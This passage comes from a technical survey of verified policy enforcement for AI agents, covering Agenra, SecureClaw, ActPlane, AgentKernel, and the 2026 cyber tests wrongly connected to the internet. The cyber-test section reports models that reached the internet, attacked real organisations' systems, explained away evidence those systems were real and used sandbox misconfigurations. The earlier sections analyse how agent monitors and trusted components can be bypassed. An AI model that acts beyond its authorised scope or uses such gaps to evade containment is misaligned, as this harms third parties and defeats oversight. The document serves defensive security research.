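The Python code has no comparable proof, and an error there can defeat a correct decision by the core. When translating the policy, the code might turn a limit of one email into a limit of ten. It might also send the core Alice's address to check and then give the email tool someone else's. The guarantee also depends on the agent framework, because the core's refusal has no effect if the framework catches it, writes it to a log and runs the tool anyway.

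The core also relies on each tool's declared effects. Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch-deletion tool without declaring all of its effects. The core checked the declared deletions correctly, but the tool also deleted something undeclared. This breaks Zhang and Zhang's condition that a tool produce only the effects the monitor has checked.

Labels can be wrong from the start. If somebody registers the confidential report as Public, an approved email could carry its full text under the first policy. `Sanitize` might remove names from the report's tables but leave them in the footnotes, and its output would still count as public. The directory might return an address that Alice stopped using last year, and the agent could then write only to that address.

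After a tool returns a result, Agenra can also use a scanner to adjust the result's label. The scanner might detect an account number written in digits but miss one written in words, which would leave the label wrong.

Finally, Lean code depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, the code that handles memory and files while a program runs. In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a weekend test of lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct. An AI agent ran about 105 million tests on randomly altered inputs. It found one memory fault in the Lean runtime and none in the library's own code.

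To read *n* bytes from a file, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. When *n* was close to the largest number the machine could represent, this sum wrapped around to about 23. The runtime then tried to read the file into that space, so the data could overwrite the memory beyond it. A 156-byte compressed file was enough to trigger the fault. The proofs about lean-zip couldn't have exposed it, because they assume that the runtime works.

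The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.1* (2026) announced a fix three days after the date of the last affected version listed in the blog post. Agenra's proofs use Lean 4.19, an older version that has the fault. An attacker could exploit it only by getting the core to request such an enormous block of data, and a monitor that exchanges short messages with Python may never do so. Still, anyone deploying Agenra should check which version of Lean they are running.

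Lean's proof checker has had a bug too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports one that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. The bug gives little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith, but it matters to a company that accepts proofs from strangers.

### How a wider permission can block a workflow

Suppose that an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its policy has two permissions, in this order:

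1. Delete B once.
2. Delete A once.

For each deletion, Agenra uses the first permission in the list that matches and still has uses left. An engineer now widens the first permission so that it covers either A or B. This looks like a harmless change, because the agent can still make every single request that it could make before. But the permitted sequences change:

| Sequence of deletions | Old policy | New policy |
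|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Allow | Refuse |
| B, then A | Allow | Allow |
| A, then A again | Refuse | Allow |
| B, then B again | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the new policy, deleting A uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover B. If the agent makes the deletions in separate calls, it deletes A and then can't finish the task. The new policy also allows it to delete A twice, which the policy was supposed to prevent.

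The change broke two of the six workflows that Shivakumar and colleagues wanted to keep. Both delete A and then B, one in a single batch and the other in separate calls. Comparing single requests would miss the problem, and so would a test run that happened to delete B first.

A better way of choosing permissions would help only in part. When a batch lists both deletions, the monitor could look ahead and save the first permission for B. But it would still allow A twice, and it can't look ahead when the calls arrive separately. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. When a request for A arrives, the monitor has to use one of them. Using the first prevents the agent from deleting B next, and using the second prevents it from deleting C, so no fixed method works in both cases without information about the next request.

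Barth and Mitchell studied the same problem in licences for digital media in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic* (2006). In their example, a customer has one play of any song from {*a*, *b*, *c*} and one play of *d* that expires on a set date. The player uses expiring rights first, so if the seller extends the expiring right to cover *a* as well, playing *a* uses up that right and the customer can no longer play *a* and then *d*. One of their solutions lets the player later change which right a past play counts against. Agenra keeps the original choice and instead checks, before a new policy goes live, whether the change would break a workflow.

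### A simulation between two sets of permissions

Let Adm(*P*) be the set of call sequences that policy *P* allows from the start of a task, for given results from the tools. A revision from *P* to *P′* preserves every workflow if

Adm(*P*) ⊆ Adm(*P′*).

These sequences can be very numerous, so Agenra looks for a simulation, which pairs each state of the old permissions with a state of the new ones. A state records how many uses each permission has left. Let *R* be the set of pairs. It must contain the two starting states, and it must meet this condition for every pair (*u*, *v*) in *R* and every effect *e*:

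if the old policy allows *e* and moves from *u* to *u′*, then the new policy allows *e* and moves from *v* to some *v′* with (*u′*, *v′*) in *R*.

If such a set exists, the new policy can match the old one step by step for as long as the old one allows calls, so it allows every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed.

For example, suppose a limit is raised from one email to two. The old policy starts with one email left and the new policy with two, which gives the pair (1, 2). After one email, the pair is (0, 1). The old policy now allows no more emails, so the new policy has nothing left to match. The set {(1, 2), (0, 1)} therefore meets the condition.

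The widened permission for A and B fails the same test. Both policies start with one use of each permission, written (1, 1). Deleting A uses the second permission under the old policy, leaving (1, 0), and the first under the new policy, leaving (0, 1). The old policy then allows B to be deleted but the new one doesn't, so no simulation exists.

Python code generates a candidate set of pairs and Lean checks it, so a mistake in the set can't lead to a false certificate. Agenra can certify some common changes without listing the pairs: a higher limit, a new permission at the end of the list, or a swap of two neighbouring permissions that never match the same request. In timing tests, a typical check took about a tenth of a second.

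The certificate covers any email body without listing every possible message, because the permissions don't depend on the body. But it applies only to new tasks that make one call at a time and receive the same results from their tools under both policies. The check can also reject a harmless change, so a rejection doesn't prove that the change would break a workflow.

### 51 revisions and a second email

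Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 revisions. They included all 24 ways of ordering four permissions, along with additions, removals and changes to limits, objects, arguments and address look-ups. A separately written program worked out which revisions preserved every workflow:

| | Preserve every workflow | Break a workflow |
|---|---:|---:|
| Certified as one of the common changes | 16 | 0 |
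| Certified by a listed simulation | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | 0 | 30 |
| **Total** | **21** | **30** |

For each of the 30 revisions that broke a workflow, replaying a lost sequence confirmed the loss. This is the best possible result on this set, but the team wrote the revisions itself, and engineers in ordinary companies may make very different changes.

Agenra also certified one real change, in which Dyad, an open-source agent application, raised its free limit from five messages to ten. Dyad restores a failed message to the user's allowance and renews the allowance over time, but the Agenra version does neither. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages sent one after another within a single period.

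The simulation checks only whether the new policy allows everything that the old one did, so a certificate doesn't mean that a revision is safe. A policy that allowed everything would pass. In the email example, the new policy had one use left when the old one had none, and the simulation did not cover what the agent might do with it. When the team raised the email limit in the report task to two, Agenra certified the change, but the agent could then send a second email if the reviewer approved it. Raising the limit on directory look-ups to two was also certifiable, but it only let the agent check Alice's address again.

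The opposite can happen too. Removing the permission to delete A broke five of the six deletion workflows but didn't allow anything forbidden.

Once somebody has written down what must never happen, Agenra can check for it by searching every sequence of calls and approvals up to a chosen length. For the report task, the safety property is that at most one email is sent, and that any email has a body from `Sanitize`, goes to Alice's address and has an approval. The search found no violation in sequences of up to eight events when the limit was one, but when the limit was two it found a violation, the second email. Longer sequences take much more time to search. A search of up to six events took less than a second and visited 66,575 states, while a search of up to eight took over two and a half minutes and visited more than 12 million.

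### Bugs in verified compilers and distributed systems

Agenra is too new for outsiders to have tested it for long, but other verified software, such as CompCert, has faced much harder testing. CompCert translates C programs into machine instructions. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes its guarantee that, if compilation succeeds and the C program does nothing that the language leaves undefined, the resulting instructions behave as the program should.

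Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it along with ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one correct result. The team compared the results from several compilers, a method called differential testing that Cedar's developers later used. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs across the 11 compilers.

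Researchers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which processes the C text first. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which should always be true but came out false because CompCert compared the values as unsigned numbers. Two other bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. The description did not stop CompCert from trying to put the number −44,432 into a 16-bit field, which was too small for it. The next program in the chain caught the error. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

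Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, although it found some at that stage in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proofs to part of the faulty front end.

Bugs later turned up in other trusted parts. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) mentions a rarely used instruction that CompCert printed incorrectly, and two instructions whose formal description omitted the fact that they overwrote temporary storage.

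Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They found 16 bugs through testing and reading the code. The two studies together give this picture:

| Software | Location | Bugs found |
|---|---|---:|
| CompCert | Unverified front end | 6 |
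| | Description of the PowerPC processor | 2 |
| | Verified optimisation steps | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | Code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 |
| | Specification | 2 |
| | Verification tools | 3 |
| | Verified protocols | 0 |

The last row is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. They found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing bug totals between the verified and unverified systems, since the verified ones were research prototypes with far fewer features.

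The other bugs were often simple. One server used line breaks to separate commands but didn't check for line breaks inside a command, so a client could hide a second command in the first. Another accepted a duplicated network message and applied an old update again. A function generated from verified code crashed when another server had fallen far behind, because it ran out of memory and the proof didn't cover memory use.

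The specification bugs were harder to notice. The team changed seven lines of one system so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the program still passed verification because its specification did not require each request to take effect only once. The system's developers replied that they had not meant to guarantee this.

A bug in the verification tools was more alarming. If the proof checker crashed, the surrounding tool reported success, even when the program being verified contained a false claim.

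### What carries over to policy compilers

Agenra has the same weak points around its verified core as these systems do. Python passes messages to and from Lean, and a line break in an email address or a truncated message could disrupt that exchange. If the Lean process crashes, Python must treat the crash as a refusal.

Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for such problems that duplicates messages, causes disk errors and deliberately makes verification fail, and it detected 13 of their 16 bugs. A company using a verified monitor could test the surrounding code similarly, by killing the core during a call and checking that the tool doesn't run.

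The seven-line experiment also has a counterpart for policies, in which Shivakumar and colleagues altered their policies in 67 systematic ways. Seven altered policies would not load, five allowed something forbidden, 22 lost useful behaviour and two did both. The other 31 gave the same verdicts as before. An unchanged verdict may mean that the altered rule was redundant or that the properties being checked don't cover what the rule was for.

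The CompCert result carries over less well. Csmith generates only C programs with an agreed meaning, so a disagreement between compilers was a reliable sign of a bug. Agreement was reassuring because Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. But two translations of a written policy can contain the same misreading, as NOMOS's compiled and handwritten rules did for cabin changes.

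Proofs also removed the hardest source of errors in CompCert, since optimising a program without changing its meaning is difficult. Deciding whether a call matches a list of permissions is usually much easier, so a proof of that step leaves a larger share of the risk in the policy. The proof is still useful, since testing found six bugs in Cedar's Rust evaluator and authoriser.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the code around the distributed systems made a server crash or hang, which somebody would soon report. But a policy that allows too much can go unnoticed, and an attacker can also look for a gap that random tests are unlikely to reach.

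Stating the safety property separately from the policy lets a search find places where the two disagree. When Shivakumar and colleagues removed the origin rule, their search found an email that violated the property. But the property requires only that the body come from `Sanitize`. Like the policy, it doesn't specify what `Sanitize` must receive, so the search can't find an email made by passing unrelated text through `Sanitize`.

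## SecureClaw, ActPlane and the analysis of trusted components

An error in Agenra's Python code can undo a correct decision by its Lean core. A designer can find such weak points in advance by listing the components of the trusted computing base (TCB), assuming that each fails in turn, and working out which guarantees fail with it.

A list of trusted components can leave out one that the guarantee depends on. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) includes the policy engine, the code that validates permissions, the sandbox controls and the audit system in its trusted computing base (TCB). It leaves out language models and classifiers because they can make mistakes, but accepts that some policies will depend on a classifier's answer. If a classifier labels a confidential file as public and the policy engine then lets the file out, the classifier's mistake has broken the guarantee,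 so the classifier belongs in the TCB too.

### How SecureClaw sends an invoice

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) includes this kind of analysis of its own system. The system aims to let an action take effect only if the policy has authorised that exact request, and to keep protected data, apart from short summaries, out of the agent runtime (the model and the software that runs it). It treats the runtime as hostile and trusts a gateway, a handle store, a policy engine and an executor.

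Suppose the agent has to send an invoice to an approver. The gateway fetches the invoice, puts it in the handle store and gives the runtime a handle, such as `INV_42`, with a short summary (vendor A, $4,200, due Friday). The handle is only a reference, and the runtime can't exchange it for the invoice.

The model then proposes sending `INV_42` to the approver. The gateway adds the identity of the caller and the session, writes out the whole request ρ in a fixed form, and computes

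*h* = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, Canon(ρ)),

a short code that nobody can compute without the secret key *k*. The policy engine checks the request against its rules and returns a decision that applies only to *h*.

The executor is the only component that can reach the email service. It recomputes *h* from the request it receives and checks that the approval is genuine, recent and unused. It waits until these checks pass before fetching the invoice from the handle store and sending it. If the runtime changes the recipient after the approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses the request.

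### What each failure costs

The second column below follows Ma and Schmid's table. The third follows from the design.

| Failed component | What fails | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Nothing beyond what the summaries release and the policy allows | Both guarantees |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the data it reads; approvals may rest on a false description of the request | The executor still refuses requests that have no approval |
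| Handle store | Secrecy of the stored data; a handle may point to the wrong document | The executor still refuses requests that have no approval |
| Policy engine | Authorisation, because it can approve forbidden requests; secrecy of the data in those requests | Handles still keep protected data from the runtime |
| Executor | All control over actions; secrecy of the data it fetches | No guarantee about actions |

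Failure of the executor is the worst case because the other components can only influence an action through it. A denial from the policy engine does not stop a payment unless the executor enforces it, and a failed executor can send the invoice to anyone without a policy check. The executor also exchanges handles for real data, so its failure breaks both guarantees. A gateway failure is nearly as bad, since a malicious gateway could describe a harmful request as harmless, but it would still need approval from a working policy engine.

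Adding components can weaken a guarantee of authorised action. SecureClaw has an optional version that uses two policy evaluators so that neither learns the whole request. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that one malicious evaluator can return a false result with a valid authentication code, so authorisation depends on both evaluators being honest, whereas the simpler version depends on one policy engine. The policy check also takes about 149 milliseconds with two evaluators, compared with 15 in the simpler version.

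### Which rows have evidence

A theorem supports the first row. If an attacker controls the runtime, the probability that the executor accepts an unauthorised, altered or repeated request is at most

Pr[forged approval] + Pr[two requests share a code].

Both are tiny. The theorem assumes that every action passes the executor and that the request contains every detail that can change its effect.

Tests support the same row. Ma and Schmid wrote 25 attacks in which a hostile runtime changed the recipient, forged or reused an approval, or switched sessions. The executor refused all of them and accepted four legitimate requests. No test covered a failure of the gateway, handle store, policy engine or executor, so only reasoning supports the other four rows.

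The closest experiment switched off one protection at a time. Agents passed protected data to one another in 5 of 24 attacked cases without handles, even with the executor's checks on, but in none with handles on and the checks off. The sample is small, but the results support the claim that neither protection can replace the other.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 4 of 629 cases (0.6%), compared with 31.5% without a defence. When there was no attack, the agent completed 60.8% of its tasks, compared with 70.1% without a defence. In the four successful attacks, every component worked as designed, but the policy allowed the type of action without tying it to the right person or object. In three of them, the attacker chose the target.

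The failure table lists programs, so it omits the labels that mark which fields the gateway should protect. Ma and Schmid tested these separately by randomly leaving some protected fields unlabelled. Protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked cases when 1% of those fields were unlabelled, and in 85 when 20% were. Labelling up to 20% of harmless fields as protected caused no leaks and barely affected the agent's work, so a deployer should label too many fields rather than too few. An automatic detector found 99.2% of protected fields, but because each task had about 45 such fields, it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks.

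### ActPlane's rules in the kernel

SecureClaw requires the executor to be the only route to the outside world, but a coding agent has many routes. It can write a script that runs `git commit` and then run the script. A tool-call monitor would receive only the request to run the script.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts its monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files, start other programs or use the network. It runs its checks with eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. With 32 rules active, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9%.

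This rule, with comments added, comes from a real project:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"     # label the agent's processes

rule no-delete-data:
  block unlink "/data/moltbot/**"  # no deletions in this folder
    if AGENT                       # by anything with the label
  because "Never delete R2 data; the mount IS the bucket."
```

The label spreads to every program the agent starts, so the rule also covers deletions by a script. Other rules depend on earlier events. For example, one rule stops a commit unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

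ActPlane has two levels of rules. A privileged process loads the higher-authority rules before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself while it works, because it often has information that the operator lacks, such as which command runs a project's tests. A checker in the kernel rejects any addition that would weaken a higher-authority rule.

### The compiler that ActPlane leaves outside

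Zheng and colleagues count the kernel engine and the higher-authority policy as the trusted computing base (TCB). They exclude the compiler and the runner, which loads the rules and starts the agent, "so their bugs weaken only the agent's own rules".

Whether this is true depends on what compiles the higher-authority rules. The paper describes only one compiler, and the runner "compiles and loads policy before the target starts". Documentation for ActPlane's loader describes the configuration it installs as exactly the structure the compiler produces. The higher-authority rules therefore pass through the compiler too, and a bug in it can weaken them.

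If the compiler misread `**` as covering only files directly inside the folder, the agent could delete anything in a subfolder. The written rule would still look right, but the kernel would enforce the compiled version. The checker wouldn't help, because it compares the agent's additions with the compiled rules, including the faulty one.

Normal use wouldn't reveal the fault either. ActPlane's rules can block an operation, kill a process or send a notice, and any operation that matches no rule goes ahead. If the compiler drops or narrows a rule, the operations that the rule should have caught run without a refusal or a message.

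Zheng and colleagues describe no separate check of this first compilation. Before the real agent starts, an operator could check it by putting a dummy file in a subfolder and having a process with the agent's label try to delete it. A small program that turned the compiled table back into readable rules would also help, provided it shared no code with the compiler.

The claim does hold for rules that the agent adds later, because the checker stops those rules from changing inherited ones. A compiler can also stay outside the TCB for the other rules if a component inside the TCB checks its output, as Lean does for Agenra's simulations. Without such a check, ActPlane's compiler and runner belong in the TCB, which increases the trusted code from about 1,800 lines to about 5,000.

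### Rules that compile but miss violations

ActPlane's tests suggest that badly written rules are a bigger problem than compiler bugs. A language model translated 607 instructions from software projects into ActPlane rules. All of them compiled, and only two needed a second attempt.

Compiling rules proved much easier than catching violations. In a separate test of 38 rules, ActPlane detected 77.2% of 114 violations. It produced the right outcome in 75.8% of all 190 cases, including harmless ones, compared with 48.9% for the best defence that checked tool calls. Many misses came from rules that were too narrow. Zheng and colleagues gave the translating model evidence about the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to correct and let it revise the rules once, which fixed 26 of the 28 cases. Since nobody had changed the compiler, the original faults were probably in the rules. But an operator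 can only make such a repair after learning about a violation.

A language model can also write the higher-authority rules, because ActPlane grants that status to any rule loaded before the agent starts. In a test of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, a model wrote the rules from each task's description, without human tuning. The agent had behaved unsafely in 106 tasks without ActPlane, and the rules stopped it in 78 of them. They also intervened in 16% of the tasks where the agent had behaved safely.

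The 28 misses had other causes, and a perfect compiler would not have prevented them. In some cases the harm was in a chat message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane doesn't inspect. In others the agent changed something inside a service, such as a database, by a route that the kernel checks didn't cover.

### A signed limit on every policy

Four attacks on SecureClaw succeeded because the policy allowed too much and there was no other restriction. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a design meant to contain this error. They point out that engines such as Cedar "fail open" when a policy is too permissive, because the policy is the only authority and the system has nothing to compare it with.

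AgentKernel gives each agent an identity card that states the most it may ever do. A central registry signs the card, so any later change to the limit invalidates the signature. Policies can restrict the agent further but can't extend the limit. An action needs permission from every set that applies:

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

Suppose the shop's support agent has a signed limit set by its developer. The operator copies an administrator's permissions into the policy by mistake. The agent has also just read an untrusted web page, so the current context rules out sending emails:

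- *S*(developer) = {look up order, refund, email}
- *S*(operator) = {look up order, refund, email, change bank details}
- *S*(context) = {look up order, refund, change bank details}

The only permissions in all three sets are {look up order, refund}. The operator's mistake has no effect, because the signed limit doesn't include changing bank details.

If the developer also included that permission by mistake before the registry signed the card, the intersection becomes {look up order, refund, change bank details}, and the agent can redirect a customer's money. The signature is still valid, because it only proves that nobody has altered the limit since the card was signed.

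A limit that is too wide does no harm while the operator's policy is narrower. But an operator who trusts the limit may allow everything inside it, and then the developer's mistake alone is enough to cause harm. The mistake can also spread to other agents. If the support agent creates a helper, AgentKernel only requires the helper's limit to lie within the support agent's, so the helper may be able to change bank details too.

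A Cedar forbid policy could impose the same ceiling, but an administrator who can edit the shop's policies could delete it. That administrator couldn't sign a new identity card, so a limit in the card is harder to widen by accident and also slower to correct. Zou and colleagues leave open who should write that limit.

### What one mistake can cost

| What goes wrong | SecureClaw | ActPlane | AgentKernel |
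|---|---|---|---|
| The model follows an attacker's instructions | The agent can do what the policy allows | The agent can do what no higher-authority rule blocks | The agent can do what every permission set allows |
| The operator's policy allows too much | The extra actions take effect | The extra actions take effect unless the agent's own rules stop them | The extra actions take effect only within the signed limit |
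| The enforcing component fails | An attacker can take any action available to the executor and read the data it fetches | An attacker can get past the rules for every agent on that machine | An attacker can get past the limits on the agents that component controls |

In principle, AgentKernel handles an operator's mistake best, but it does so by trusting a registry that many organisations may share. Anyone who stole the registry's signing key could issue cards with any limit for any agent, so one theft could do far more damage than one failed executor. Zou and colleagues describe AgentKernel's trusted computing base (TCB) as large. It includes two classifiers based on language models, one that filters what the agent reads and one that judges doubtful actions.

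AgentKernel has the weakest evidence. Zou and colleagues argue for its guarantees from the design, and have left machine-checked proofs and thorough measurements for later. SecureClaw and ActPlane have public code and test results, but nobody has tested ActPlane's claim about compiler bugs. One test would be to deliberately corrupt a compiled higher-authority rule and check whether anything reports it before the agent starts.

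### Small engines and changing policies

ActPlane's kernel engine has about 1,800 lines of code, which a determined reviewer could read in a few days. But the trusted computing base (TCB) also includes the higher-authority policy, and the 607 translated instructions produced 1,283 lines of rules. The instructions came from many projects, so no single agent would need all of those rules. The largest project had 66 enforceable policies, and the engine accepts up to 128 rules at once.

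Rules also change more often than the engine. Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files from 64 projects and found that about 74% of the policies that software could check depended on details of the project or the current task. A project that changes its test command or moves its data folder may therefore need new rules.

In the 361-task safety test, the model wrote usable rules for 303 tasks. A reviewer could have approved the engine once for the whole test, but would have had to read 303 policies to know what it was enforcing.

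## The cyber tests of 2026 that were wrongly connected to the internet

Nobody has seen a compiler bug weaken one of ActPlane's rules. But in 2026, several companies' safety tests were missing a simple restriction, that the agent must not reach the internet, and nobody noticed for months.

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides secret information (the flag) on a machine in a simulated network and tells the model to break in and find it. Anthropic used some exercises built by Irregular, a company that specialises in such tests. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do. Outsiders' safety therefore depended mainly on the test environment being isolated from the internet.

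### A sealed environment with an open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model reached the internet during an exercise and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The mismatch was the same each time:

| | Internet access |
|---|---|
| What Anthropic intended | None |
| What the prompt told the model | None |
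| What the configuration allowed | Live access |

Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a case in which an unknown software flaw, not a setting, had defeated the isolation. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. They occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and four of the six affected the same organisation. The earliest incident was in April, so the open connection had apparently gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

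In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which had happened in January, before the other three, and brought the total to seven runs. The July review had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed some from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the missed transcripts in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that is to investigate the incidents. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This process found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

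At least one exercise had therefore been online in January, six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic had to work out from transcripts which runs had been online. A reliable record of each run's actual network settings would have shown this directly.

### Irregular's other clients

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident. According to OpenAI, its models were also told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration let them reach the internet.

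Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) adds later details from Meta. In a test in early July, an unreleased version of the model Muse Spark 1.1 obtained information from an outside website and altered the site's database. Meta's security staff then reviewed over 10,000 records of what the model had done.

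The evidence about Google is less direct. EconoTimes relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google confirmed a case from May in which a Gemini model reached systems at three companies during a test that Irregular ran. The EconoTimes article gives no details of the prompt or the settings.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario". Irregular had invented a company name for the target, and its background check missed a real domain with the same name. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The matching name explains why some models went to a particular website, but they could reach it only because the internet connection was open, and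 a better name would not have closed it.

In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a simpler explanation. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that he said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day. He also mentioned time pressure, as Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

### Why nobody noticed

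The statement in the prompt had no effect on the network, and it may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it is offline has a reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to this false belief. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real.

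In one incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. It had inferred what was authorised from a configuration that was wrong.

Better wording would have helped in that case. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Claude Mythos 5, the model in another incident, hardly changed its behaviour when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates may not carry over to real systems, but even the lower one is far too high for a model's judgement to replace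 a network block.

The wrong setting was also hard to notice because it caused no error. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, so their results looked normal. Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and most came after hundreds of turns. Suppose that the rate was exactly 1 in 10,000 and that runs were independent. The chance of at least one incident in a batch of 1,000 runs would be

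1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A tester who read every log in the batch would therefore most likely find no incident, even if the connection had been open throughout. Automated monitoring doesn't easily solve this, because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of attacks the model is supposed to attempt.

The two companies' division of work also hid the contradiction, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment. Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose, because real attackers use it and some scenarios are unrealistic without it, so an open connection may not have looked wrong to an engineer who didn't know what the prompt said.

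Hiring an outside tester doesn't settle who is responsible. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised questions about Meta's own containment and monitoring, even though Irregular had misconfigured the test. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and has since resumed them with new practices for its partners:

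- Block internet access by default, except for the connection to the model itself.
- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the exercise can be solved.
- State limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as facts about the environment.
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

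Checking that an exercise can be solved matters because, in two of the three incidents reported in July, the model started looking elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target.

Anthropic also found that models had used misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, so the problem is not limited to Irregular. None of these misconfigurations led to a breach of an outside system.

Irregular plans to document each exercise's setup more clearly with its clients and to recheck its exercises before each run. Rechecking is necessary because a configuration can become unsafe without anyone editing it. For example, Irregular may invent a company name that matches no real website, and somebody may register the domain a month later. This is a form of configuration drift, in which the deployed settings gradually stop matching what their authors intended.

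### Generating every setting from one definition

Drift can also begin when several files have to express the same rule. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three teams that maintain a model gateway, an agent's workflow and a filter on tool calls. All three use the same threshold for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. When the threshold changes, two teams update their files and the third doesn't. The third file still works, so no error reveals the difference.

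Chen and colleagues propose declaring such rules once, in a small policy language, and having a compiler write the settings for every component. The compiler can also check that the outputs are consistent, for example that the generated network rules allow a connection to a web service that an agent's skill needs. Each output includes a hash, a short code computed from the source, so a program can find files generated from an older version.

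A shared definition could have prevented the contradiction in the cyber tests. One line could produce both the prompt and the network rule:

```
internet = none
  -> prompt:    "You should not access the internet."
  -> firewall:  block all outgoing connections
                except to the model's API
```

But Anthropic and Irregular would both have had to use this definition, and somebody would still have had to install the firewall rule. If the isolation controls were never configured, as Lahav said, a correct but unused file would have made no difference. One wrong line in the definition could also open the connection in every exercise generated from it.

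The hash has a similar weakness. It identifies the source a file came from, so it would still match if someone edited the file by hand without changing the hash.

The same setting can also have different effects in different parts of a system. One of Chen and colleagues' thresholds sets how closely a message must resemble a known kind of request. A value of 0.70 worked in the agent's workflow but failed their tests at the gates for tool calls, where messages contain extra data that lowers the similarity score. They had to reduce the threshold to 0.65.

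The components also differ in what they can express. In the paper's example, the source lists the hosts the agent may contact, such as `api.slack.com`. One output is for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Its standard network rules can't identify a host by name, so the generated rule uses IP address ranges. Somebody would have to check that those ranges don't allow more than the source does.

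The evidence for this approach is still limited. The language already runs in production for its original purpose, choosing a model for each request. The newer outputs are prototypes, and Chen and colleagues haven't tested the tool-call gates inside a running protocol server.

Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, applies the same idea to seven coding tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Let *D* be the single definition of an agent, *T*(*D*) the file generated for tool *T*, and ops(·) the set of operations that a file permits once the tool has read it. If the compiler adds and removes nothing, and *T* reads the file as intended, then

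ops(*T*(*D*)) = ops(*D*).

Any limit the system has checked in *D* therefore holds in every generated file. The assumption about reading is essential, because a tool that ignored a field it didn't recognise could end up with more permissions than the definition gave. Madatha hasn't yet tested this assumption, but estimates that testing it for one tool would take a day.

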